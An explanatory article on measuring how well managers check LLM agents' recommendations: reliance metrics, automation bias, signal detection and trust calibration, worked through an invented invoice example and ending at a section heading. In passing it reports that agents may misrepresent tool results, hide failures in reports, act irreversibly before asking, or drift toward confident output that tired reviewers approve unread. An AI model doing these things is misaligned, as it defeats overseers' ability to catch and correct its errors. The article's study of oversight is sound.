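# How well managers check recommendations from AI agents: measuring decision quality, trust calibration and time-to-action

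## A manager reviewing an AI agent's recommendation

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having a person watch, check and, where necessary, overrule an automated system. In organisations, software often recommends an action, and a manager approves it, changes it, rejects it or passes it on to someone else. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and firms that sell AI tools tell their users to check the output. Neither guarantees that the checking works. That has to be measured, and psychologists, economists and computer scientists have each supplied part of the method.

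The AI agents discussed here are built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM agent carries out several steps with tools and then recommends or takes an action. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes two parts of such a system. The model turns a goal in ordinary language into a plan, and an "action layer" carries out the plan through files, databases and outside services. The user therefore hands over discretion as well as labour, because the agent decides how to do the job.

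Suppose a firm wants help deciding whether to pay a supplier's invoice. An older system might return a score, such as a 12% chance that the invoice is a duplicate, and leave the manager to decide what to do. A chatbot could answer a question about the invoice, but the manager would have to think of the question and paste in the facts. An agent looks up the purchase order, selects the records that seem relevant, writes a short justification and fills in the payment form. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, makes the same distinction between predictions, which are inputs to a decision, and an LLM's recommendations, which are proposed actions that come with rationales.

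An AI agent takes over some of the manager's work but leaves the manager with more to check. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how the checking grows. An overseer judges a single output with a risk score, and open-ended text that often has no single correct answer with a chatbot. With an agent, the overseer also has to check intermediate actions, which accumulate faster than a person can meaningfully review them.

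In a hypothetical case, an accounts-payable manager receives 200 recommendations from an AI agent, each to pay or hold one invoice. An auditor who has seen neither the recommendations nor the manager's decisions later works out the right answer for every invoice. Researchers call these independent answers the ground truth. Compared with the ground truth, the agent was right on 160 invoices and wrong on 40. The manager doesn't know this when deciding, and the 40 wrong recommendations look much like the others, with the same layout and equally confident reasons.

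### From arrival to payment

In one of the 40 cases, a supplier has billed the firm for twelve pumps, but the warehouse received ten. The agent recommends paying the invoice. It checked the invoice against the purchase order, which also lists twelve, but never opened the delivery record.

So the review can fail before the manager has seen anything. What an agent does can differ from what the user asked for, which Passi and Singh call the "goal-plan-execution gap". This happened with the pump invoice, when "pay what we owe" became "match invoices to orders". Mitchell and colleagues note that an agent may also call a real tool with the wrong parameters, misrepresent what the tool returned, or produce a report that conceals a failure.

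The manager then receives the recommendation and reads in the summary that the invoice matches the purchase order and that the supplier is in good standing. Both statements are true. To catch the error, the manager has to think of a document that the summary leaves out, and find it. Under time pressure, people take shortcuts instead. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they oversee coding agents. One habit they found was taking test results as guarantees that the code was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' own company, and checking code differs from checking invoices, but a manager might similarly take a green tick beside "matches purchase order" as a guarantee that the invoice is correct.

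The manager then decides whether to approve the payment, change the amount to cover ten pumps, reject the payment and hold the invoice, or escalate the case to the purchasing department. Approval takes one click. The other options take more work, and escalation also needs someone in that department with time to answer. Under the minimum standard in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), approval is substantive only if the approver can inspect the evidence and the objections, request further checks, and genuinely override or escalate. Otherwise, the checkpoint risks becoming a formality. Mitchell and colleagues also describe "approval fatigue", in which users who keep approving prompts stop paying close attention to them.

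The payment should go out last, only after the manager's review. If an opaque agent does something irreversible before it asks the manager, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) classes the exchange as notification rather than control.

### The manager as judge, the agent as advisor

Long before LLMs, psychologists studied a laboratory version of this situation called the judge-advisor system. One person (the judge) makes an initial judgment, receives advice, and then makes a final decision for which the judge alone is responsible. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) applied this procedure to AI advice. Participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation and answered again. Researchers can measure the effect of the advice directly by comparing the two answers.

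*A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 studies, most of them laboratory experiments with human advisors. When people estimate a quantity, they move on average about one-third of the way from their own figure to the advisor's. This suggests that they don't simply rubber-stamp advice, but managers in an accounts department may rely on it more, for two reasons. People favour their own opinion less strongly when choosing between options, such as whether to pay or hold. They also end up closer to the advisor when they haven't made their own estimate beforehand, and a manager working through a queue will usually see the recommendation first. However, participants whom experimenters had made to feel powerful used advice less, so managers might use it less than students do. The typical participant was a student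 or layperson with an anonymous advisor and a few minutes to decide, so these findings don't settle how a manager treats an agent's recommendation.

Researchers who study automation have the opposite concern, automation bias, which is the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own searching and thinking. In a discussion of hiring software, *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues. It covers omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, where a person follows a system's wrong instruction. Approving the pump invoice is both, since the agent did not flag the delivery and recommended payment. Recommendations from agents will often lead to both errors together, because anyone who accepts the proposed action also accepts the search behind it.

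An experiment reported in *Automation* compared people's performance on the same events with and without an automated aid. The aid caused omission errors that general complacency could not explain, but it also modestly improved performance on the events where it did not err.

Wrong AI suggestions can make even experienced professionals much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers had a smaller drop, from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers had simulated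 the AI, and 12 wrong suggestions out of 40 after a spotless start is close to a worst case, so these results should not be used as a forecast for any particular office. For LLMs specifically, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial that found significant automation bias in physicians' diagnostic reasoning.

### Formal and real authority

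Automation bias treats the rubber stamp as a lapse of attention. Economists have shown that it can also be a sensible choice. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model a subordinate proposes a project, and a boss can pay a cost to study the options. A boss who has studied them picks the best one. A boss who has not studied them approves the proposal, because overruling it blindly might lead to something worse. The boss's expected payoff is

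E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where E is the probability that the boss becomes informed, B the value of the boss's preferred project, e the probability that the subordinate is informed, α the fraction of B that the boss can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and g(E) the cost of the boss's study. A small increase in E is worth B(1 − e·α) to the boss, before the cost. The better informed the subordinate, and the closer the two sets of aims, the less it pays the boss to look. Overload and urgency push the same way, and real authority drifts to the subordinate while formal authority stays where it was.

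If the AI agent takes the subordinate's place in the 1997 model, the manager's behaviour over 200 invoices looks rational rather than lazy. Park explicitly applies the model this way, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though managers keep the sign-off. Park also adds a party missing from the 1997 model, the vendor, whose training choices limit which recommendations the system can produce. The firm can neither see nor renegotiate those choices. But this defence of rubber-stamping assumes that the manager knows e and α, as the boss in the model does. A manager who believes that the agent is right 95% of the time, when the true figure is 80%, will check too seldom and think that is reasonable.

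### Whether the checking helps

Mitchell and colleagues argue in a position paper that current agents weaken the abilities that oversight needs, or in their phrase, "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983, that operators get less practice as a system does more, and so are less ready when it fails. For example, a manager whose agent handles the routine invoices loses the practice that helps them notice an odd one. Passi and Singh add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as evidence of success and train on them, the system can shift towards confident, easily skimmed output that tired reviewers approve without checking closely.

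They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions. That difference is real, but it does not show that adaptation fails. Much of their evidence on lost skill comes from related activities, such as essay-writing with an LLM, and from developers' accounts of their own boredom. We cannot estimate from this evidence how much skill an accounts manager loses after six months of reviewing an agent's recommendations.

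Others question why a less accurate person should correct a more accurate system at all. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the philosophers' "track-record" argument that if an authority reliably outperforms you, combining your own reasons with its verdict tends to lower your accuracy. In the invoice example, a manager who approves everything ends with 160 right decisions. A manager who overturns one recommendation in ten at random reverses 16 right ones, corrects 4 wrong ones, and ends with 148. Reviewing the invoices beats approving them all only if the manager is more than four times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one.

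People do not reliably meet that standard. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants answering a set of low-confidence questions adopted the AI's suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong. At those rates, the manager would make about 139 right decisions, 21 fewer than by approving every recommendation unread. The real figure could be much higher, because the study's questions were hard and a manager knows the firm's suppliers. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) shows mathematically that a bias towards accepting AI advice improves performance when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can harm it when the person is more accurate.

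Lange accepts the track-record argument only in part. He thinks the user should defer by default, but hold back when the case falls outside the domain where the system has proved itself, when there are signs of bias or recurring error, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when the user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. A manager who remembers the warehouse complaining about missing pumps has evidence of this last kind. Raees and Papangelis (2026) warn in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that someone who accepts everything from an accurate system will score well while merely complying. Such a manager would keep accepting everything even if the agent's right answers fell from 160 to 120.

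The two camps disagree less than they seem to. If oversight does degrade the overseer, there is a stronger case for deferring to an accurate agent and a greater need for an independent way to notice when it stops being accurate. Both arguments depend on how well a given manager separates good recommendations from bad ones, which has to be measured. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* therefore recommends that evaluators measure detection, the quality of interventions, time, cognitive load and recovery, and give no credit merely for having an approval button.

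Reliance, calibration, quality and speed describe how well the manager handled the 200 invoices. Reliance is how many of the 40 wrong recommendations the manager accepted and how many of the 160 right ones the manager rejected. Calibration is whether the manager's trust in the agent matched the agent's actual reliability, overall and invoice by invoice. Quality is how good the final decisions were, judged by the auditor's answers and the cost of the mistakes. Speed is how long each invoice took, from the arrival of the recommendation until the payment or hold went through.

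## Reliance: counting wrong advice accepted and right advice rejected

A manager relies on an AI agent when the final decision follows the agent's recommendation, whatever the manager thinks of the agent. For example, a manager with a long queue may approve recommendations from an agent they distrust. This behaviour is easier to observe than an attitude, but researchers measure it in about a dozen ways, and two of those measures can give opposite impressions of the same manager.

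Comparing them also requires the manager's first judgment on each of the 200 invoices, to pay or to hold, recorded before the manager sees the agent's recommendation and makes the final decision. Suppose the first judgments are right on 140 invoices and the agent is right on 160. The manager and the agent initially agree on 132 invoices, and the manager keeps those judgments. They disagree on the other 68, and the manager switches to the agent's answer on 48 of them.

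### How often the manager follows the agent

The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the agent's recommendation. Here it is (132 + 48)/200, or 90%.

The agent's advice did not produce most of that agreement, because the manager had already reached the same answer alone on 132 of the 180 invoices. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, call this overlap the match rate. They recruited 300 people to judge, with AI help, whether university students would graduate or drop out. Final decisions matched the AI's suggestion 73% of the time. But when participants had answered first and the AI then disagreed, they changed their answer only 35% of the time. Someone whose initial judgments resemble the AI's can agree with it often and still be unwilling to change their answer when it disagrees.

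The switch fraction removes the overlap by dividing the number of switches to the agent's answer by the number of initial disagreements, here 48/68, or 71%. One of the formulas in Campagner (2026) instead divides the switches by all the recommendations given, which would give 24% for the same manager. Neither version distinguishes the 33 switches that corrected a mistake from the 15 that created one.

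Even when the agent's accuracy is known, the agreement fraction doesn't determine the manager's accuracy. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) derives the range of final accuracy possible at any given level of agreement. The manager overrode 20 of the 200 recommendations, and would have finished with 180 right decisions if all 20 had been wrong, or 140 if all 20 had been right. So 90% agreement with an agent that is right 80% of the time fits any accuracy from 70% to 90%. Aiming for agreement equal to the agent's accuracy doesn't help either, because a manager who accepts exactly 80% of the recommendations may be accepting all 40 wrong ones and 120 of the right ones.

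Schoeffer and colleagues turn the range into a score, Q, which is 0 at the bottom and 1 at the top. The manager overrode 9 wrong recommendations and 11 right ones, which leaves 158 right decisions, or 79%, and a Q of (79 − 70)/(90 − 70) = 0.45. Twenty random overrides would give an average Q of 0.2, so the manager did better than chance. But at 50% agreement, random overrides would average 0.5, so Q is not a safe comparison between managers who agree with the agent at very different rates.

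When the decision is an amount, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the manager first thinks that the firm owes a supplier €8,000, the agent recommends €10,000, and the manager settles on €9,500. The weight of advice is 1,500/2,000, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the manager ignored the advice, and 1 means the manager adopted it. The average shift of one-third that Kämmer and colleagues reported for human advisors is a weight of advice. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis prints the formula inverted.) The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it exceeds 1 when the final estimate overshoots the advice. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a study of pathologists, avoids the second problem by dividing the shift by the sum of the shift and the remaining distance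 to the advice. This also gives 0.75 here. If the manager had settled on €11,000, the usual formula would give 1.5 and the pathology version 0.75.

A weight of 0.75 is desirable if the firm owes €10,000 but not if it owes €8,000. Even wrong advice can be worth taking if it is closer to the truth than the person's first guess. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked people to estimate how many beans were in a jar, before and after advice from an LLM. One jar held 403 chickpeas, so someone who first guessed 150 would do better by following advice of 300.

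### Eight ways a decision can turn out

To judge whether reliance was appropriate, researchers need to know whether the person's first judgment, the AI's advice and the final decision were each right. When there are only two possible decisions, this gives eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis found three views of how to label them. The traditional view compares the advice with the final decision and ignores the first judgment. The appropriateness view, which Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, counts only the cases where person and AI disagree at first. The dominance view, from Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, concerns how much a technology influences people's decisions, for better or worse.

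| Manager first | Agent | Final decision | Invoices | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 16 | over-reliance | not counted | detrimental reliance |
| wrong | wrong | right | 0 | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial under-reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | 11 | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
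| wrong | right | right | 33 | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | 15 | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | 9 | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | 0 | under-reliance | not counted | detrimental under-reliance |
| right | right | right | 116 | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial reliance |

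On the traditional view, the over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the manager accepted, which is (16 + 15)/40, or 78%. The under-reliance rate is the share of right recommendations that the manager rejected, which is 11/160, or 7%. By these rates, the manager appears to approve nearly everything.

The denominator matters here too. The appendix to Raees and Papangelis defines over-reliance more narrowly, as the number of correct first judgments that people changed to wrong ones after seeing the advice, divided by the number of all initial disagreements. That gives 15/68, or 22%. Two studies could therefore report over-reliance of 78% and 22% for identical behaviour. From here on, "over-reliance" has its traditional meaning.

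Schemmer and colleagues object to the traditional rates because they mix influence with coincidence. The manager accepted 149 right recommendations, but on 116 of those the agent merely confirmed the first judgment, so they are no evidence that the manager can recognise good advice. Their alternative is a pair of ratios:

RAIR (relative AI reliance) = switches to right advice / cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

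RSR (relative self-reliance) = right answers kept against wrong advice / cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

The manager's RAIR is 33/44, or 0.75, and RSR is 9/24, or 0.375. When the manager is initially wrong and the agent is right, the manager switches to the right answer three times in four. When the manager is initially right and the agent is wrong, the manager gives up the right answer five times in eight. A perfect reviewer would score 1 on both measures. Some studies combine the two into accuracy with initial disagreement, the share of disagreements that end in a right decision. The manager's score on this measure is (33 + 9)/68, or 62%, but a stubborn person and a gullible one can get the same score.

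Schemmer and colleagues measured the two ratios in an experiment where 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant classified 16 reviews, answering before and after seeing the AI's prediction. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. Without explanations, RAIR was 30% and RSR was 72%, so participants gave up wrong answers 30% of the time when the AI was right, and right answers 28% of the time when it was wrong. They were almost equally reluctant to switch in both cases, although the paper takes the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice and rely on themselves. Highlighting the words behind the AI's prediction raised RAIR to 39% and changed RSR little, to 69%, which is modest evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

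The dominance view has a label for every row, but the labels can be confusing. "Beneficial over-reliance" is a switch from a wrong answer to the agent's right one, which both other views count as a success. The view's statistics are odds ratios. One ratio in Campagner divides the odds that a case ends with the person giving up a right answer for wrong advice by the odds that it ends with the person keeping a right answer against wrong advice. For the invoices, that is (15/185)/(9/191), or 1.7, so people gave up right answers for wrong advice more often than they kept them against it. The matching ratio for wrong first answers divides the odds of keeping them by the odds of giving them up, which is (11/189)/(33/167), or 0.29.

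The choice of measure can change what a study appears to find. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with feature-based explanations, meaning people took more good advice, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation, meaning they also took more bad advice. The test for positive dominance on the same data was inconclusive. In *Under what influence*, Cabitza (2026) argues that measures of influence pick up what agreement scores miss. Cabitza's example is decisions about MRI scans, where people held on to their first answers so strongly that it undermined the AI's potential benefit.

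### When the manager and the agent make the same mistake

On 16 invoices, the manager and the agent were both wrong from the start. The pump invoice could easily be one of them if the manager, like the agent, doesn't open the delivery record. The traditional view counts these cases as over-reliance, while the appropriateness view leaves them out.

Schemmer and colleagues give two reasons for leaving it out. If the person's first judgment, the AI's advice and the final decision are all the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. They also see an ethical difference between an AI that leads someone into an error and one that fails to correct an error the person would have made alone.

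Two more invented managers show why a study needs both the over-reliance rate and RSR. The first initially gets only 9 of the 40 difficult invoices right, and keeps all nine right answers against the agent's advice. This manager's over-reliance rate is 31/40, as in the original example, but RSR is a perfect 1. The agent's advice did not overturn any right answers, so training the manager to resist it would be pointless. The manager needs to get better at assessing invoices. The second manager initially gets 8 of the 40 right and keeps three. RSR is 0.375, as in the original example, but 37 wrong recommendations get through instead of 31, a difference that RSR alone would not show. A study should also report the shared mistakes separately, which in the original example were 16 of the 40 wrong recommendations.

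Mistakes shared by people and AI are probably not rare. *Beyond AI advice* pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks ranging from skin-cancer diagnosis to detecting fake videos. When one unaided person was right and the AI was wrong, a second unaided person's answer differed from the AI's only 47% of the time. Some cases mislead both people and AI. Managers may also share an agent's mistakes if they work from records it selected.

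Setting these cases aside also assumes that the agent's agreement had no effect, which is doubtful. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted self-diagnosis, cites evidence that people become more certain when advice matches their first judgment. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) adds that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can make people examine its reasoning less. A manager who felt uneasy about the pump invoice might have looked for the delivery record if the agent had not also said "pay".

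*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* shows how to look for such false confirmation. The researchers kept only the samples where the pathologist's estimate was more than five per cent off both with and without AI help. They then analysed the samples where the AI's output was in line with the unaided estimate separately from those where it was not. For invoices, a cleaner test would be to have the manager recheck a random selection of first judgments without seeing any recommendation. If the manager corrects more mistakes this way than after the agent has agreed, the agreement is doing harm. The invoice example can't show this, because it assumes that managers never change a judgment the agent agrees with. That assumption is why two rows in the table are empty, and a real study should check them.

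### Telling right from wrong, or just accepting more

A manager who starts rejecting more wrong recommendations may have become better at spotting them, or may be rejecting more recommendations of every kind. Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities by treating a wrong recommendation as the signal to detect. Rejecting a wrong recommendation is a hit, and rejecting a right one is a false alarm. The manager's hit rate is 9/40, or 22.5%, and the false-alarm rate is 11/160, or 6.9%.

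Imagine that every recommendation arouses some amount of suspicion in the manager, and that wrong ones arouse more on average. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes the standard model, in which suspicion follows a bell curve for each kind of case and the two curves have the same width. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"). At zero the person can't tell the two kinds apart. The manager rejects whatever arouses more suspicion than some threshold, and a second number, the criterion c, locates that threshold:

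d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the mean of the bell curve. For the manager, d′ = −0.76 − (−1.49) = 0.73, and c = 1.12. A c of zero would mean no bias, so 1.12 is a strong bias towards accepting recommendations. The estimate of d′ is imprecise because there were only 40 wrong recommendations, and its rough 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 1.25.

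Suppose the firm warns the manager about the agent's mistakes. The manager becomes warier, with a c of zero, but no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, so d′ stays at 0.73. The manager would then reject about 26 of the 40 wrong recommendations instead of 9, and over-reliance would fall from 78% to 36%. But the manager would also reject about 57 right recommendations instead of 11, an increase that the over-reliance figure alone would not show.

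Bo and colleagues tested three ways of making 400 people more careful with LLM advice: a disclaimer, highlighting of words with high model uncertainty, and hints in place of a direct answer. The interventions reduced over-reliance, but they generally reduced useful reliance too. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on one of the two tasks, a set of logic questions from a law-school admission test.

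When an AI is usually right, people can also raise their overall score for appropriate reliance just by lowering their threshold for accepting its advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants corrected wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%), and the paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) recommends d′ and c because accuracy and agreement can conceal a shift in how much evidence people demand.

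A strong bias to accept is not a fault in itself. The best threshold depends on how common wrong recommendations are and on what each kind of mistake costs. If right decisions cost nothing, the manager should reject a recommendation only when the suspicion it arouses is at least this many times as likely to come from a wrong recommendation as from a right one:

(right recommendations / wrong recommendations) × (cost of rejecting a right one / cost of accepting a wrong one)

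Right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by four to one, so the threshold should be 4 if both mistakes cost the same. The manager's actual threshold on this scale is e raised to the power d′ × c, or about 2.3. By the equal-cost standard, the manager is too quick to reject, even though they approve nine recommendations in ten. Their threshold would be right if accepting a wrong recommendation cost about 1.8 times as much as rejecting a right one. The ratio may be a good deal higher in an accounts department, because it is harder to recover money from a supplier than to pay a week late, but the firm has to work out the ratio before it can judge whether the manager is careless.

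*Beyond AI advice* applies the same theory with two differences. It counts following right advice as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm, which leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of c. More importantly, it uses only cases where the manager initially disagreed with the AI, which removes whatever the manager's own knowledge contributed before the advice arrived. On the 68 disagreements, the manager's d′ is only 0.36. The table compares this with rough values calculated from two studies' published averages.

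| Cases of initial disagreement | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice manager (invented) | 75% | 63% | 0.36 |
| *Beyond AI advice*, ten datasets | 34% | 20% | 0.43 |
| Schemmer and colleagues, no explanations | 30% | 28% | 0.04 |
| Schemmer and colleagues, with explanations | 39% | 31% | 0.23 |

The invented manager follows the agent's advice far more readily than the people in these experiments, but is about as good as they are at judging when to follow it. Sensitivity is low in every row, which means people are bad at telling right advice from wrong, whether they follow advice a lot or a little.

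Because z is infinite for rates of 0 and 1, a careful manager who rejected 9 of 40 wrong recommendations and none of 160 right ones would have an infinite d′. The usual correction adds half a case to each count and one to each total. The manager's rates become 9.5/41 and 0.5/161, and d′ is about 2. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction when measuring how well people distinguish AI teammates from human ones.

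### Asking for a judgment first

RAIR and RSR require a first judgment, so researchers use a sequential protocol, in which people answer before and after seeing the advice, as in the judge-advisor studies. In a concurrent protocol, the manager sees the invoice and the recommendation together, as would happen in most offices. A concurrent study of the 200 invoices would yield four totals: 149 right recommendations accepted, 11 right ones rejected, 31 wrong ones accepted and 9 wrong ones rejected. Researchers could calculate over-reliance, under-reliance and d′ from these totals, but they couldn't divide the 31 into the 15 mistakes the agent caused and the 16 the manager would have made anyway.

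But asking for a first judgment may change the behaviour under study. Bo and colleagues defend the practice. They argue that crowdworkers have no stake in the questions, so showing the advice at once gives them little reason to think and makes over-reliance look artificially high. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer the concurrent protocol, which shows the advice with the question, because many real decisions involve no independent judgment beforehand and because people may anchor on their first guess. Both arguments imply that people will accept less advice, including wrong advice, if they have to answer first.

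Spillner and colleagues found the opposite when they assigned 152 participants to see the AI's suggestion immediately and 146 to answer first. Each participant judged the same 15 students, and the AI was wrong about four of them. Those who answered first accepted significantly more of the wrong suggestions, with or without explanations. People who had already put effort into a case seemed more open to a second opinion, even when it was wrong, although the researchers had half expected bored participants to stick to their first answers.

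The result is hard to reconcile with earlier work, which Spillner and colleagues also describe. Buçinca and colleagues found that answering first reduced over-reliance compared with seeing the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In a study of veterinary radiologists, those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI. The radiologists were professionals doing their own kind of work, whereas Spillner's participants imagined working in a student support office and lost nothing by being wrong. Spillner's study also used only four wrong suggestions, the same four for everyone, which is limited evidence for a general claim. The radiologist study is probably the better guide for an accounts manager, but the direction of the effect of answering first is not settled. If a manager's RSR is measured with first judgments, it may not apply to ordinary work done without them.

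One way to reduce the problem is to use a cognitive model to infer how people rely on AI. Schoeffer and colleagues report that Tejeda and colleagues built such a model for a concurrent protocol and tested its predictions in image-classification experiments. A simpler option is for a firm to ask for first judgments on a random part of the queue and show the recommendation immediately on the rest. The firm could calculate RAIR and RSR from the first part. Comparing the over-reliance rate in the two parts would show how much asking for a first judgment had changed the manager's behaviour.

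### Why people reject right advice

The classic account of under-reliance is algorithm aversion, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) described as people avoiding algorithms after seeing them err. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, list several possible causes of under-reliance: people overestimate their own ability, remember a machine's past errors, can't see how it works, or were already uncomfortable with automation. On this account, a manager who sees an agent make one embarrassing mistake, such as holding an important supplier's payment for no reason, could reject its correct advice on many later invoices.

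Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore reported the reverse, that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment, and called it algorithm appreciation. Much of the apparent aversion to algorithms may be ordinary attachment to one's own first answer. In the sequential studies, people whose first answer was wrong often rejected the AI's right one, 66% of the time in *Beyond AI advice* and about 70% of the time in the hotel-review study. But people also discount human advice, moving only about a third of the way towards a human advisor's estimate. *What's the Difference?* cites a finding that people who heeded advice used it to a similar extent whether the label said it came from an AI or from peers. A study can separate aversion to algorithms from attachment to a first answer by presenting some of the same recommendations as a colleague's.

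Under-reliance is also easy to underestimate if the rate includes recommendations the manager already agreed with. The manager rejected 11 of the agent's 160 right recommendations, or 7%, but 116 of the 160 only confirmed what the manager already thought. All 11 rejections were among the other 44 invoices, where the agent corrected the manager, so the manager rejected 25% of the corrections.

### Whose reliance researchers have measured

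Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour, and 22 of 729 search results met their criteria. Ten of the 22 take the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Sixteen report plain accuracy, 13 over-reliance and only 8 under-reliance, so rejecting good advice gets less attention than accepting bad advice. Twenty use a sequential protocol, in which people answer before seeing the AI's advice, and four use a concurrent one, with some using both.

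Twenty of the 22 studies used lay participants, typically crowdworkers, and about half of the 22 list this as a limitation. In seven, the researchers simulated the AI. The tasks include sorting birds by species, planning trips and solving logic puzzles, usually in one sitting, so reliance couldn't develop over weeks. An accounts manager, by contrast, knows the suppliers, answers for the payments and uses the same agent every day. Knowing the suppliers might raise d′, and seeing the agent get hundreds of invoices right might push the manager towards accepting everything. The 22 studies are therefore more useful for their methods than for predicting results in an office.

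The methods also need adapting, because most of these experiments had a fixed right answer and let participants only accept or reject the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that an LLM's output can be partly correct. Suppose the agent recommends paying for twelve pumps, the manager first decides to reject the invoice outright, and the auditor's answer is to pay for ten. The manager and the agent disagree and are both wrong, a combination that has no row in the table of eight. If the manager then decides to pay for eleven, the final decision follows neither the agent nor the manager's first judgment. Escalating the invoice to the purchasing department would not fit the table either. A study that allows such decisions has to set its rules for counting them before it begins, because otherwise the over-reliance rate will depend on who counts them.

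## Trust calibration: whether confidence matches reliability

The invoice manager accepted 31 of the agent's 40 wrong recommendations, perhaps believing they were right, or perhaps just to get through the queue. Better information about the agent would help if the manager was mistaken, and a shorter queue would help if time was short. Researchers have to ask the manager to find out which reason applies.

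In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) describe trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They say trust guides reliance, especially when a system is too complex to understand fully, but does not fully determine it. For example, a manager who trusts an agent may still check a €90,000 invoice.

Researchers often conflate trust calibration with appropriate reliance. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that studies have measured both by how often people follow an AI's predictions. The typical experiment makes the AI more or less trustworthy and checks whether people follow it more or less. This is a fair test of behaviour, but it can't show whether a manager followed a recommendation out of trust or because they were in a hurry.

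### What trust questionnaires measure

Jian and colleagues created one of the most cited trust questionnaires in 2000. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) describes how they built it. University students rated how closely certain words related to trust in general, trust between people and trust in automated systems. A cluster analysis of the ratings produced 12 factors, which became the basis of the scale. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) lists the six aspects covered by another questionnaire, Trust in Automation: the system's reliability, its predictability, the user's familiarity with it, the developers' intentions, the user's general propensity to trust, and overall trust.

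According to *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), Lee and See based trust on what a system does (performance), how it works (process) and why someone developed it (purpose). A total trust score can hide differences between these aspects. One manager might think the invoice agent's makers are honest and its workings are clear, yet doubt its accuracy. Another might think the reverse and get the same total.

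Questionnaire scores also can't be compared directly with an agent's accuracy. They can show that one manager trusts the agent more than another does, or that trust rose after training. But a score of 5.6 out of 7 can't show that trust is too high, because nobody knows what score an agent with 80% accuracy deserves. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) adds that most trust measures depend on context, so a score from a driving study can't serve as a benchmark for an accounts department. To measure calibration, researchers need a question whose answer they can compare with the agent's record, such as "How many of the next 100 recommendations will be right?"

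### Calibration, resolution and specificity
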